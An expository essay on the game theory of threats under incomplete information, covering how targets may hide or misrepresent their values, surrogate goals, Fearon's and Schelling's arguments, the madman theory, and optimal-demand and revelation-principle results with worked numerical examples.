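# Hiding and faking values under threat, and what a threatener can learn

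## Threats made without knowing the target's values

In a threat, one party (the threatener) declares that it will harm another (the target) unless the target gives something up. Kidnappers, pirates and ransomware groups (criminals who lock a victim's files and sell back the key) make threats for money, and states threaten each other. A threat works only if the target minds the harm more than it minds giving in, and the threatener has to judge this without observing it directly. A target may therefore gain by hiding its values or faking others, and the threatener may gain by finding out what the target really values. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, models this as bargaining under incomplete information, in which at least one side does not know what the other wants or how badly. Misrepresentation here means any word, act or silence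 by which the target tries to give the threatener a false belief about the target's values.

### The basic game

In the simplest version, the threatener names a demand and a harm, and the target either meets the demand or suffers the harm. Here *d* is the size of the demand, *v* is the target's loss from the harm in the same units, and *c* is the threatener's own loss from inflicting it.

| | Target gets | Threatener gets |
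|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target pays | −*d* | +*d* |
| Target refuses | −*v* | −*c* |

The target does best to give in when the demand is smaller than the threatened loss and to refuse when it is larger. We assume it gives in when the two are equal. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, uses a game in which the threatener demands 5. If the threat is carried out, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A target that is sure the threatener will carry out this threat gives in.

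The assumption that the threatener always carries out a refused threat is a strong one. Once the target has refused, carrying out the harm gains the threatener nothing and usually leaves it worse off. Clifton points out that a target that looks ahead will see that the threatener will have no reason to act, so it will refuse and the threat will fail. A threat can work against such a target only if the threatener has commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to an act it may later prefer not to do. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways of making a threat plausible: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be or appear irrational. Clifton adds that a threatener who deals with targets repeatedly can build a record of carrying out its threats.

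The assumption of full commitment also separates the threatener's doubt about the target's loss from the target's doubt about the threat. A target that would lose 80 but sees only an even chance that the threat will be carried out will pay at most 40. So will a target that would lose 40 and is certain the threat will be carried out. If either refuses a demand of 50, the threatener cannot tell whether the target cares little about the harm or doubts the threat. With full commitment, the threatener can conclude from a refusal that the demand exceeded the loss.

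The order of moves matters for a similar reason. In Clifton's version both sides choose at once, so the threatener may decide to threaten while the target decides to refuse, and harm follows even though neither side has hidden anything. If the threatener commits first and the target sees it, this cannot happen, and any threat that is refused and then carried out must result from something the threatener did not know.

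### What the threatener may not know

The most obvious thing a threatener may not know is the size of the target's loss, *v*. A ransomware group that has locked a company's files may not know whether the company has good backups, and so whether *v* is negligible or large enough to nearly ruin the company.

The threatener may also misjudge how much the target values what it must give up. This looks like a small problem when the demand is for money, since a demand for 30 costs any target 30. The problem is large when kidnappers demand the release of a prisoner or a state demands a strip of territory. A government that would lose 80 from the threatened harm refuses if it values the prisoner at 90, and a government that would lose 20 refuses if it values the prisoner at 30. A threatener who sees only the refusal learns that the government values the prisoner more than it would lose from the harm,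 but not how large either amount is.

A threatener who could inflict several harms may not know which would hurt the target most. Suppose a blackmailer could burn a warehouse or publish a letter, and knows that one would be a loss of 100 to the target and the other a loss of 40, but not which is which. The target's values are then hidden even though the blackmailer knows both numbers, and the target would like the blackmailer to pick the less damaging harm.

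### Two running examples

One recurring example is the even-spread case, in which the target's loss from the threatened harm is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The target knows the number, but the threatener knows only these odds. If the threatener demands 30, the target pays whenever the loss is at least 30, which happens 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, the target refuses and suffers the harm.

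In the two-value example the loss is either 40 or 100, each with probability one half. A demand of 40 gets paid for certain. A demand of 100 gets paid half the time, and so does any demand between the two numbers. (The blackmailer who picks blindly between the warehouse and the letter is in exactly this position.)

In both examples, the demand is a sum of money, and the two sides care only about average gains and losses. The threatener also loses nothing by inflicting the harm, a simplification that makes threats more attractive than they often are.

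### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Such situations are hard to reason about because the threatener's best demand depends on what it believes the target would lose, while the target's best way to influence that demand depends on what it believes about the threatener's belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games and proposed a way around it.

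The proposal is to imagine a lottery before the game starts. The lottery draws each player's type, which is one possible set of all the player's private characteristics, including what it wants and believes. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. This turns ignorance of the rules into ignorance of a chance event, which game theorists already knew how to analyze. In the two-value example, the target has two possible types, with losses of 40 and 100, and the lottery is a coin toss.

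The threatener's prior belief is the odds it starts with. As the target acts, the threatener updates this belief by Bayes' rule, ruling out the types that would have acted otherwise and reweighing the rest. In the even-spread example, the average loss is 50 at the outset. If the target pays a demand of 30, the threatener now believes the loss is between 30 and 100, with an average of 65. If the target refuses, it believes the loss is between 0 and 30, with an average of 15.

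In such a game, what Harsanyi called a Bayesian equilibrium is a plan for every type of every player such that no type could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. In one equilibrium of the two-value example, the threatener demands 100, the type with a loss of 100 pays, and the type with a loss of 40 refuses. The threatener collects 50 on average, more than the certain 40 it could get by asking for less, so it has no reason to lower its demand. Half of its threats end in harm, even though everyone reasons correctly.

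A demand made without knowing the target's values is a form of screening, in which the uninformed side makes an offer and learns the other side's type from whether it accepts or refuses. In signalling, the informed side acts first and the other side draws its conclusion from the act. For example, a company might run its business from backup copies for a week before anyone has threatened it. This signals that it would lose little from an attack on its data, provided that a company without good copies would lose too much by doing the same.

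An outcome is separating if the types behave differently and so reveal themselves, and pooling if they behave alike and stay hidden, whichever side moves first. The two types separate at a demand of 100 but pool at a demand of 40, because both pay and the threatener learns nothing about which type it faces. The type with a loss of 100 then keeps 60 that a fully informed threatener would have taken. Economists call this saving an information rent, and here it measures how much the target gains from secrecy.

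The shared lottery is the most artificial part of the construction. A pirate and a shipowner, for example, rarely agree on the odds that the shipowner is rich. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose beliefs cannot come from a shared lottery, but most later work keeps it, as do the running examples.

### Why the target does not simply tell the truth

Once the model includes types and priors, bad luck can partly explain a carried-out threat, since the threatener may have guessed too high. But the target knows its own loss and could state it. In the even-spread example, a target whose loss is 20 refuses a demand of 30. The target then loses 20 and the threatener gets nothing. A payment of 10 would have left both better off, so something must prevent them from reaching that deal.

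*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders go to war, and its answer also applies to threats. Wars are costly, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two parties who dispute 100 dollars. Either can start a fight that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. Rational leaders who go to war have failed to agree on any such settlement.

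One common explanation was that each side misjudges the other's strength or willingness to fight. Fearon accepts that this happens, but he denies that it explains enough. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something that one of them knows and the other does not. Both would avoid a wasteful fight by sharing it. The cause of war, then, cannot be lack of information alone. It has to include whatever stops the better-informed side from disclosing what it knows, and for Fearon that is the incentive to misrepresent: a state that exaggerates its willingness to fight may get a better deal. (He also gives a separate explanation, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep to a settlement.)

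Fearon's model is close to the basic game. One state seizes as much of a disputed good as it likes, and the other acquiesces or fights. If the first state knows everything, it takes the most that the second will accept without fighting, and no war occurs. If it does not know the second state's costs of fighting, and its own are not too large, its best choice carries some risk of war. Fearon then lets the second state make an announcement beforehand that does not itself change either state's payoffs. As long as the first state does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever the announcement, and the risk of war does not change.

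The even-spread example shows why. A target with a loss of 80 who could convince the threatener that the loss was only 30 would face a demand of 30 instead of 80, and would keep 50. Every other target also gains by claiming the lowest loss the threatener will believe. A threatener who understands this ignores the claim, so a target whose loss really is 20 cannot convince the threatener of it. Understating one's loss from a threatened harm is the same tactic as exaggerating one's willingness to fight, since both make refusal look likely.

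Fearon finds the pattern in July 1914. On the 21st the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders had already discounted such statements. Three days earlier Secretary of State Jagow had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. A cabinet in a crisis may not act much like a rational player, and the German leaders had their own motives for not asking too directly about Russia's intentions. Still, the sincere warning failed for the reason the theory gives.

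In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for conflict, and that a sufficient account leaves the outbreak of any particular war to chance. The even-spread example supports his objection. With a demand of 30, the theory predicts harm in 30 cases out of 100, but chance determines which ones. This is a defect for anyone explaining why one kidnapping went wrong, though hardly one for a threatener or target choosing a policy over many encounters.

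### Where the question was posed

Harsanyi wrote about the general problem before Fearon did, in *Bargaining in ignorance of the opponent's utility function*, published in 1962 from a 1957 working paper. Fontaine (2010), in *The homeless observer*, traces how Harsanyi's interest moved over these years from what the social scientist does not know about people to what people do not know about each other.

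Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* raises the narrower question of whether a target could fake its values as a defence against threats. A surrogate goal is one that an agent adds to its values so that threats are directed at that goal instead of at what the agent cared about before. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob could threaten to kill her. She adopts a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, hoping that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead.

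Baumann then corrects his description, noting that Bob's choice of threat depends on his beliefs about Alice's utility function (the numerical scale on which she ranks outcomes), and only indirectly on the function itself. Alice might therefore do better to only pretend that she minds the sphere. Bob would then threaten her with something she does not mind, and the threat would arguably fail altogether. But Bob may see through the pretence and threaten her life after all. Baumann says that misrepresentation may be an interesting strategy against threats, but leaves it beyond the scope of the post.

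Clifton's agenda brings the two lines of thought together. It adopts Fearon's idea that agents have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and suggests that the same literature may explain when rational agents make and carry out threats. It also reports a result by Fey and Ramsay on bargaining before a war. If both sides know the costs of fighting, and only their military strengths are private, a peaceful settlement exists if and only if the costs are large enough. Clifton doubts that this result covers enough cases, because each side's costs are likely to be private as well, and the two sides may find it especially hard to agree on a prior for them. In a threat, the target's cost of conflict is *v*, which the threatener does not know in either running example.

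## What a target can misrepresent, and when it pays

To exploit a power to hurt, a threatener needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him," as the economist Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. The target can lie about both, as well as about what it can give and how it makes decisions.

Most of these lies work by making the threatener expect a refusal, and Ellsberg worked out how likely a target must think a threat is to be carried out before he should give in. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains the method with a bank robbery from Ellsberg's lectures. A woman in New York passed a teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money, and he handed over $3,420. Suppose the teller loses 20 if he hands over the money, 100 if he refuses and she throws the acid, and nothing if he refuses and she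 doesn't throw it. He should give in if he thinks the chance that she would throw it is more than 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk, which is *d*/*v* in the notation of the basic game.

A target gains by making its critical risk look high. If the teller could convince the woman that he would lose only 25 from the acid, she would expect him to hold out unless he thought the chance of harm was above four in five. He could also claim that he would lose 60 by handing over the money, perhaps because he would lose his job, which would make his critical risk look like three in five. In either case, a robber who could convince him only of an even chance of harm would expect to fail. If the threatener is fully committed, the chance of harm is 1, so the target has to seem to lose more by paying than by refusing.

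### Lies about the harm, the price and the purse

The simplest lie is to understate the harm, as negotiators for captives do when they pretend not to care about them. This lowers the threatener's estimate of *v*, so it demands less, or leaves the target alone if the likely payment no longer justifies the effort. In the two-value example, a target that would lose 100 saves 60 by convincing the threatener that it would lose only 40.

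The lie can work even if the threatener only partly believes it. A demand of 100 brings in, on average, 100 times the probability that the target's loss is 100, while a demand of 40 brings in 40 for certain. The threatener starts by putting that probability at 50% and switches to the lower demand once its estimate falls below 40%, so the lie only has to lower the estimate by just over 10 percentage points. If the threatener does not believe the lie at all, the target faces the same demand of 100 that it would have faced anyway. The target therefore loses nothing by lying here, which is also why, on Fearon's argument, a threatener has no reason to listen to mere words.

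A target can instead overstate the worth of what the threatener demands, if the demand is for something other than money. Suppose a government would lose 80 from a threatened attack and values a prisoner at 50. It would release him. If it convinces the kidnappers that it values him at 90, they expect a refusal and ask for something else. If they don't believe it, they repeat the original demand and the government is no worse off. But being believed is also risky, because any threatener who can damage what the government says it values highly now knows to threaten that.

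A false claim about one's values is usually harder to prove than a true one. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that it is worth only $16,000 to him. Schelling asks how the buyer could make that claim true. The buyer likes the house because it is near his business. He could move the business, but that would cost him as much as it saved. He could instead make a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

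A target could use the same device. If it would lose 80 from the harm and stakes 70 on not paying, meeting a demand of 30 would cost it 100 in total, so it does better to refuse. The bet changes the target's incentives, so this is no longer a lie. Schelling points out a weakness of the device in the case of the house, where the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Pleading inability to pay changes the threatener's belief about the target's means, but not about how bad the harm would be for the target, so it can help a parent who could never convincingly pretend not to care about a kidnapped child. If the threatener believes the parent, it will lower its demand to what it thinks the parent can raise, or ask for something other than money. Schelling mentions ways to make the inability real, such as having one's assets legally impounded. He also defends an old English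 law that made paying off coastal pirates a serious crime. The law gave victims a reason to refuse that the pirates could see, though it may seem cruel to the victims.

Claims about money are easier to check than claims about feelings. Schelling notes that a bargainer can show audited books or a tax return, and that the tax return is better evidence because falsifying it carries penalties. The same documents can expose a false plea of poverty. A threatener who finds a hidden account returns to the higher demand and has good reason to doubt what the target says next.

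### Pointing at the wrong asset

A target may also hide which harm would hurt it most. Suppose it would lose 80 if the threatener destroyed asset A and 20 if it destroyed asset B, and the threatener can attack only one of them. A threatener who knows this threatens A and demands 80, and the target pays. If the target has convinced the threatener that B is the valuable one, the threatener threatens B and demands 80 instead. The target refuses and the threatener destroys B, so the target loses 20 instead of 80.

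If the threatener sees through the ruse with probability *q*, it threatens A after all, and the target's expected loss is

80*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 60*q*.

This is less than 80 for every *q* below 1. Even a lie that fails nine times in ten lowers the expected loss to 74. If discovery brings no penalty, the target always does better by lying than by letting the threatener know the truth.

The comparison changes if the target could have said nothing. A threatener who cannot tell which asset is which does best to pick one at random and demand 80, which brings in 40 on average, rather than demand a certain 20. The target then loses 80 half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 50, so the ruse is better than silence only if *q* is below one half. But *q* depends on what threateners have come to expect. If every target points to its less valuable asset, threateners will learn that the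 other one is worth more and attack it.

The target can reduce its expected loss further by pretending to fear something harmless. If the target does not mind B at all, like the creation of the platinum sphere in Baumann's example, the expected loss falls to 80*q*.

Such a fear is hard to fake, though. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two obstacles to adopting a surrogate goal, and both also apply to pretending to have one. First, observers learn what people value largely from what they do. If someone regularly takes trouble to avoid death but has never done anything about platinum spheres, their behavior shows that they want to live and gives no sign that they fear the spheres. Second, the threatener may know things that the target does not, such as how hard each harm would be to inflict. Even if it believes in the fear, it may find a death threat easier to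 carry out.

Baumann suggests making a real surrogate goal more tempting to threaten, though this worsens the target's bargaining position. A target that only pretends to have such a goal can exaggerate its fear without this drawback, since it never intends to give in. But an exaggerated fear is also likely to be less believable.

### The penalty for being found out

The two-asset calculation assumes that a threatener who discovers the lie returns to its original demand. The threatener may also want to punish the lie, but it cannot do this by adding a fine, because the target will pay at most 80 to save A. It has to threaten more harm instead. If it can reach both assets after all, it can threaten both and demand 100.

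The target's expected loss from lying is then 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 80*q*, and the lie beats the truth only if *q* is below three quarters. More generally, if discovery costs the target an extra *k*, lying pays only when

*q* < 60/(60 + *k*).

To be worth telling, the lie has to succeed more than half the time if the penalty is 60, and more than four times in five if it is 240.

It is less clear whether threateners would inflict such penalties. Schelling lists penalties for false information among the features that shape a negotiation. A court may impose them in a property sale, but a kidnapper has to impose them himself, and punishing a lie that has already failed gains him nothing in the present encounter. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives a reason why he might do so anyway. If a target's defence leaves threateners worse off, they have a reason to punish it to discourage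 others from using it. The punishment would fall on what the target originally cared about, because only that could have deterred the target when it was choosing its defence. The post makes this point about changing one's goals to make threats less attractive, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to a pretended fear, which leaves the threatener with no payment at all.

Hiding one's values can backfire even if the threatener never discovers them. Suppose the target values asset A at 80 and asset B at 20, and the threatener can attack both but must spend 25 preparing each attack. If the threatener knows these values, it prepares only the attack on A and nets 55, since threatening both would net 50. If it does not know which asset is worth 80, preparing one attack nets only 15 on average, while threatening both still nets 50. It therefore threatens both and demands 100, so the target pays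 20 more than if the threatener had known its values.

A successful swap would still help this target, but the threatener prefers to threaten B alone only if it is more than about 94% sure that B is the valuable asset. A lie that only leaves the threatener unsure which asset is valuable makes the target worse off.

### When the threatener believes the lie

A threatener who believes the lie may still carry out a threat. In the two-asset example, a target that tells the truth pays 80 and nothing is destroyed. If it lies successfully, it refuses to pay and the threatener destroys B. The lie saves the target 60, because it values B at only 20, but it also causes a threat to be carried out. If B is a building with people inside, the figure of 20 may also leave out most of what they lose.

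A target can also lose by keeping up a lie. Suppose a target that would lose 80 has nearly convinced the threatener that it would lose only 30. If the threatener demands 30, the target pays and saves 50. But a threatener that still has doubts may demand 50 to test the claim. A target that would lose only 30 would refuse. The lying target must either pay 50, which exposes the lie, or refuse and lose 80. It loses 30 more by refusing, which makes sense only if it would gain more than 30 in later encounters from the threatener's false belief.

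If the target understates its loss, the threatener may also respond by threatening a larger harm. Suppose the threatener wants 80 and believes the original harm would cause the target a loss of only 30. If losses grow in proportion to the harm, it will think it needs a harm about 2.7 times as large. If the target's real loss from the original harm would have been 80, its loss from the larger one would be about 213. The target still pays 80, as it would have without lying, but it would now lose far more if the payment went astray or the threatener misread its reply.

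A threatener may see little reason to keep a threat small. Schelling observes that no threat is too large to work as long as the other side believes it, because a threat that succeeds does not have to be carried out. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* raises a similar worry that Bob may threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere, to be sure that she gives in. The post suggests a fear that grows with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes threatens to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. A target could also pretend to have this fear, but its safety would then depend on Bob never doubting that the fear is real.

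### Posing as someone who never yields

Schelling distinguishes deceiving someone about facts from deceiving them about how one will act. A buyer may lie about his income, for example. Or he may declare that he will not go above 16 even though both sides know he would pay up to 20. Even a target whose losses are public knowledge can attempt this second kind of deception.

A threatener gains nothing by threatening a target that it believes will refuse every demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how a target can make its claim to be firm more believable by publicly announcing that it will never give in, so that it would lose credibility if it did. But if the threatener makes its threat anyway, a target that gives in loses its credibility as well as whatever was demanded. Schelling adds that a concession can make the other side sceptical of any later claim to be firm. The essay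 also points out that everyone has an interest in appearing firm, whether or not they are, so a rational threatener should respond only to strong evidence of firmness. A long record of refusals would be such evidence.

A target can also pose as vengeful. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a threatener demands $1,000 and can destroy the target's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to itself. If it always carries out a refused threat, it expects to gain when it thinks the chance of payment is above one in three. Suppose the target can destroy $2,000 of the threatener's money in return, at a cost of $1,000 to itself. If the threatener is sure the target would do this, a refusal costs the threatener $2,500, and the chance of payment has to exceed five in seven. A target that doesn't want revenge deters the threatener just as well if the threatener is sure it would retaliate. If the threatener carries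 out the threat anyway, the target has to spend $1,000 on retaliation, on top of the $10,000 it lost, or show that it was bluffing.

Schelling also considers targets that seem unable to understand a threat, or too stubborn to care about it. He reports, at second hand, that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a careless attitude toward injury that makes them harder to discipline. He thinks real ignorance or stubbornness may work better than pretense because it is more convincing. A target can also cut off communication so the threat never reaches it. All of this has to happen before the threatener commits itself. If the pose fails to persuade and the threatener makes a binding threat, Schelling writes, both sides lose.

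The best-known theory of feigned madness is about the threatener. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, traces it to Ellsberg's lecture on the political uses of madness, where he described two ways that seeming mad could make a blackmailer's threat credible. The blackmailer may seem unpredictable, with at least a 1% chance of doing anything, or may seem entirely rational but with abnormal values, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how US adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

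Unpredictability is usually much less useful to a target than to a threatener. If the target would lose 5,000 from the threatened harm and 20 by complying, the critical risk is only 0.4%, so a 1% chance that the threatener is mad enough to act is sufficient to make the target comply. But a threatener facing a target with a 1% chance of refusing irrationally still expects to collect 99% of the time. That small chance deters the threatener only if a refusal would be ruinous for it too, as it might be with a nuclear threat. Otherwise, the target needs the kind of madness that involves abnormal values, which makes it seem likely to refuse and not just capable of refusing.

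The evidence that feigned madness works is mixed. McManus cites a model by Little and Zeitzoff in which people who reject low offers, even when fighting would be worse for them, get better bargains. Their position is close to that of a stubborn target. In a model by Acharya and Grillo, a rational leader can sometimes gain by pretending to be crazy. But McManus also reports Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Her own statistical work found that a reputation for madness rarely helps in a crisis and makes general deterrence more likely to fail, which is discouraging for a target that hopes to keep threats away by seeming mad.

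McManus argues that studies of the question have defined madness too narrowly or too vaguely. She distinguishes leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally from leaders who seem not to weigh consequences at all, and asks whether the apparent madness covers every issue or only some. She expects it to help most when it takes the form of extreme preferences about the particular issue in dispute. Her example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis, whom opponents at first saw as extreme only about uniting German nationals. She cautions that other factors also affected the outcomes of her cases. If she is right, a government that wants to keep a piece of land would do better to seem fanatical about that land than to seem mad in general.

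Even a convincing pose may not protect the target, because a threatener who decides that nothing will move the target may use force instead of giving up. Schelling describes coercion as requiring a victim who can avoid the harm by complying. He counts it as brute force when authorities decide to exterminate a people they have despaired of making behave. Force alone cannot obtain anything that requires the victim's cooperation, so the pose is safest when the threatener wants something only the target can provide, such as a password, and most dangerous when the threatener could take what it wants without the target's help.

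## The best single demand and the limits on any procedure

A target that can't lie believably about its values can still gain by keeping them hidden, because the threatener then knows only how likely each possibility is. How much the target gains depends on which demand the threatener chooses and whether the threatener could do better with a more elaborate procedure than a single demand.

### The most profitable demand

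Let *F*(*d*) be the probability that the target's loss is below *d*. The target refuses a demand of *d* with this probability, and carrying out the threat then costs the threatener *c*. Otherwise the target pays. The threatener's expected gain is

*d*(1 − *F*(*d*)) − *cF*(*d*).

If the threatener raises its demand slightly, it collects more from every target that still pays. But some targets that were only just willing to pay now refuse, and each of them costs the threatener the payment *d* plus *c*. At the best demand the two effects cancel, which happens when

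*d* + *c* = (1 − *F*(*d*))/*f*(*d*),

where *f*(*d*) is the density of possible losses around *d*. In the even-spread example *F*(*d*) is *d*/100 and *f*(*d*) is 1/100, so the best demand is 50 − *c*/2.

A threatener who loses nothing by carrying out the threat therefore demands 50. Raising the demand from 30 to 31 would bring in 1 more from about 70% of targets and lose 30 from 1% of targets, so the threatener gains by raising it. At 50, the gain from raising the demand equals the loss. The table gives averages over all the losses the target might have.

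| Even-spread example | Losses known | Losses secret, *c* = 0 | Losses secret, *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | equal to the loss | 50 | 40 |
| Target pays | 50 | 25 | 24 |
| Target suffers in harm | 0 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Information rent | 0 | 12.5 | 18 |
| Threatener's cost of carrying out threats | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Threatener's gain | 50 | 25 | 16 |

With *c* = 0, the threatener gets 25 less when targets keep their losses secret, and targets save only half of that. This 12.5 is the information rent, and it goes entirely to targets with losses above 50. A target with a loss of 30 gains nothing, because it would have paid 30 if the threatener had known its loss and now suffers harm worth 30. The other 12.5 is lost when threats are carried out.

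In the two-value example, secrecy may not reduce targets' losses, since with a demand of 100 both types lose as much as they would to a fully informed threatener. Secrecy does help if carrying out a threat costs the threatener more than 20, because the threatener then does better with the safe demand of 40.

Secrecy helps targets most when it stops the threatener from making the threat. Suppose that in the even-spread example a threat costs 20 to prepare and another 20 to carry out. The threatener's best demand gains it 16 on average before the cost of preparation, so making the threat loses it 4 on average. If preparing the threat also revealed the target's loss, the threatener would collect 50 on average and have 30 left after that cost. Here even a target with a loss of 30 gains from secrecy, because it neither pays nor suffers the harm.

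The threatener learns from the target's answer only whether the loss is above or below the demand, so if the target pays 50, the threatener cannot tell whether the loss is 51 or 99. The answer also comes too late to use in the same encounter, because the threatener has committed to taking the payment or doing the harm.

### Turning any procedure into a report

A threatener could try a more complex procedure than a single demand, such as a series of falling demands, a menu of payments for different degrees of safety, or a long negotiation with random deadlines. There are too many such procedures to check one by one, but the revelation principle, which Myerson stated in general form in 1979, makes that unnecessary. Under this principle, for any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcomes in which each party just reports its type and can do no better than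 to report it honestly.

To see why, suppose the target hires an agent to negotiate for it. The agent asks the target for its loss, then does what a target with that loss would have done in the original procedure. If the target could gain by lying to the agent, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting like a target with a different loss, so its original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore optimal, but only because each type of target already gets at least as much as it could by imitating another.

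*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) illustrates the principle with a small crisis game. One country may challenge another, which either capitulates or resists. If it resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Each country's cost of war is high or low, and only that country knows which. In the equilibrium they examine, the challenger always issues its challenge. The other country resists if its costs are low and capitulates if they are high, and the challenger then fights or backs down by the same rule. The game reduces to a two-by-two table that gives the outcome for each pair of reported costs, with war only if both countries report low costs. A negotiation with hundreds of moves would reduce to a table of the same size if each country still had only two types.

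For a threat, the simpler procedure assigns to each reported loss *v* an expected payment *m*(*v*) and a probability of harm *h*(*v*). An honest target's expected total loss is *m*(*v*) + *vh*(*v*). Consider two types with losses *v* and *w*, where *w* is larger. Neither may gain by reporting the other's loss, so

*m*(*v*) + *vh*(*v*) ≤ *m*(*w*) + *vh*(*w*),

*m*(*w*) + *wh*(*w*) ≤ *m*(*v*) + *wh*(*v*).

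Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (*w* − *v*)(*h*(*w*) − *h*(*v*)) ≤ 0. So the type with more to lose cannot suffer the harm more often than the one with less to lose.

In 1990, Banks proved the corresponding result for international crises. In any equilibrium of any bargaining game in which only one state has private information, a stronger type of that state runs at least as great a risk of war as a weaker type. When the game is a threat, the "strong" target is the one that would lose little if the threat were carried out. It can get better terms than a more vulnerable target only by accepting a greater risk of harm, because otherwise the vulnerable target would copy it.

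### What each type is worth to the threatener

The same conditions also fix how much money any procedure can raise. Since no type gains by slightly misreporting its loss, the target's expected total loss must rise with *v* at the rate *h*(*v*). A target with no loss at all can refuse everything, so it pays nothing. Adding up from zero and subtracting the harm gives the payment

*m*(*v*) = ∫₀ᵛ *h*(*x*) d*x* − *vh*(*v*).

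With a single demand of 50, for example, *h* is 1 for losses below 50 and 0 for losses above it. The formula correctly gives a payment of 50 when the target's loss is 70 and 0 when it is 30.

Averaged over all types and rearranged, this shows that each type the threatener spares adds to its expected revenue in proportion to

*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*).

Economists call this quantity the virtual value, after Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). The first term is the most the type would pay. The second is what the threatener gives up on all the types with larger losses, which can now get the same deal by imitating this one.

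In the even-spread example the virtual value is 2*v* − 100. A target with a loss of 70 has a virtual value of 40. A target with a loss of 30 has a virtual value of −40, because letting it off for a payment of 30 would reduce payments from others by more than it brought in. If carrying out threats is free, the threatener gains by sparing exactly the types with positive virtual values, which are those with losses above 50. If carrying out a threat costs *c*, sparing a target also saves *c*, so the threatener gains by sparing every type with a virtual value above −*c*. With *c* = 20, those are the types with losses above 40. These cutoffs are the same as before, but the calculation now covers every procedure, not only single demands.

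### Why haggling does not help a committed threatener

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, reached this conclusion for shops. Their seller meets buyers one at a time and does not know what the object is worth to each of them. The seller can commit to any plan, including random prices, a sequence of offers, or rules for accepting the buyer's bids, but does best to name one price to each buyer and send away anyone who refuses it. Haggling lets the seller charge eager buyers more, because they will take a high opening price rather than risk losing the object, and the seller learns about the market from refusals. But haggling also encourages buyers to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one, and Riley and Zeckhauser prove that this drawback outweighs both advantages.

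A threatener is in effect selling safety from itself, so the proof carries over with one change. A threatener whose demand fails is left with only the cost *c*, whereas a seller who fails to make a sale can offer the object to the next customer.

The even-spread example shows how haggling loses money. Suppose the threatener demands 50 and commits to tossing a coin if the target refuses. On heads it carries out the threat, and on tails it makes a final demand of 40. A target with a loss of 55 would have paid a firm demand of 50, but now it refuses, because an even chance of losing 55 or paying 40 averages 47.5. Only targets with losses of at least 60 accept the opening demand. Compared with the firm demand, the threatener's expected revenue rises by 2 from targets with losses between 40 and 50, who would have paid nothing, but falls by 3 from those with losses between 50 and 60. Overall, it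 drops from 25 to 24.

The threatener could get the same result by tossing a coin beforehand to choose between a firm demand of 40 and a firm demand of 60, each of which brings in 24. A menu offering certain safety for 50 or an even chance of safety for 20 also brings in 24. The probability of harm can only fall as the target's loss rises, so any procedure for a single target has the same outcome as some lottery over firm demands. No lottery can do better on average than the best demand in it.

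This argument assumes that the target cares only about its average loss. A target that dreads the coin toss would pay extra to avoid it, and a threatener might then profit by haggling. The threatener must also stand by its demand after a refusal, even though asking for less would often be more profitable than carrying out the threat. Riley and Zeckhauser remark that a vendor who can get away with it does best to announce fixed prices and then give way when a sale would otherwise be lost. Customers who expected this would wait for the lower price.

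### Limits that hold for every bargaining game

In a diplomatic crisis, no one sets the rules of bargaining the way a shopkeeper does. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, study crises in which one state privately knows what it would get from a war, which is its "type". They allow offers and counteroffers in any order and any amount of talk beforehand. Their main result covers games in which neither the rules nor the players introduce chance once the type is drawn. All types that settle must get the same terms, since a type with worse terms would otherwise imitate one with better terms. The remaining types fight, so the outcome is the same as it would be after some take-it-or-leave-it offer.

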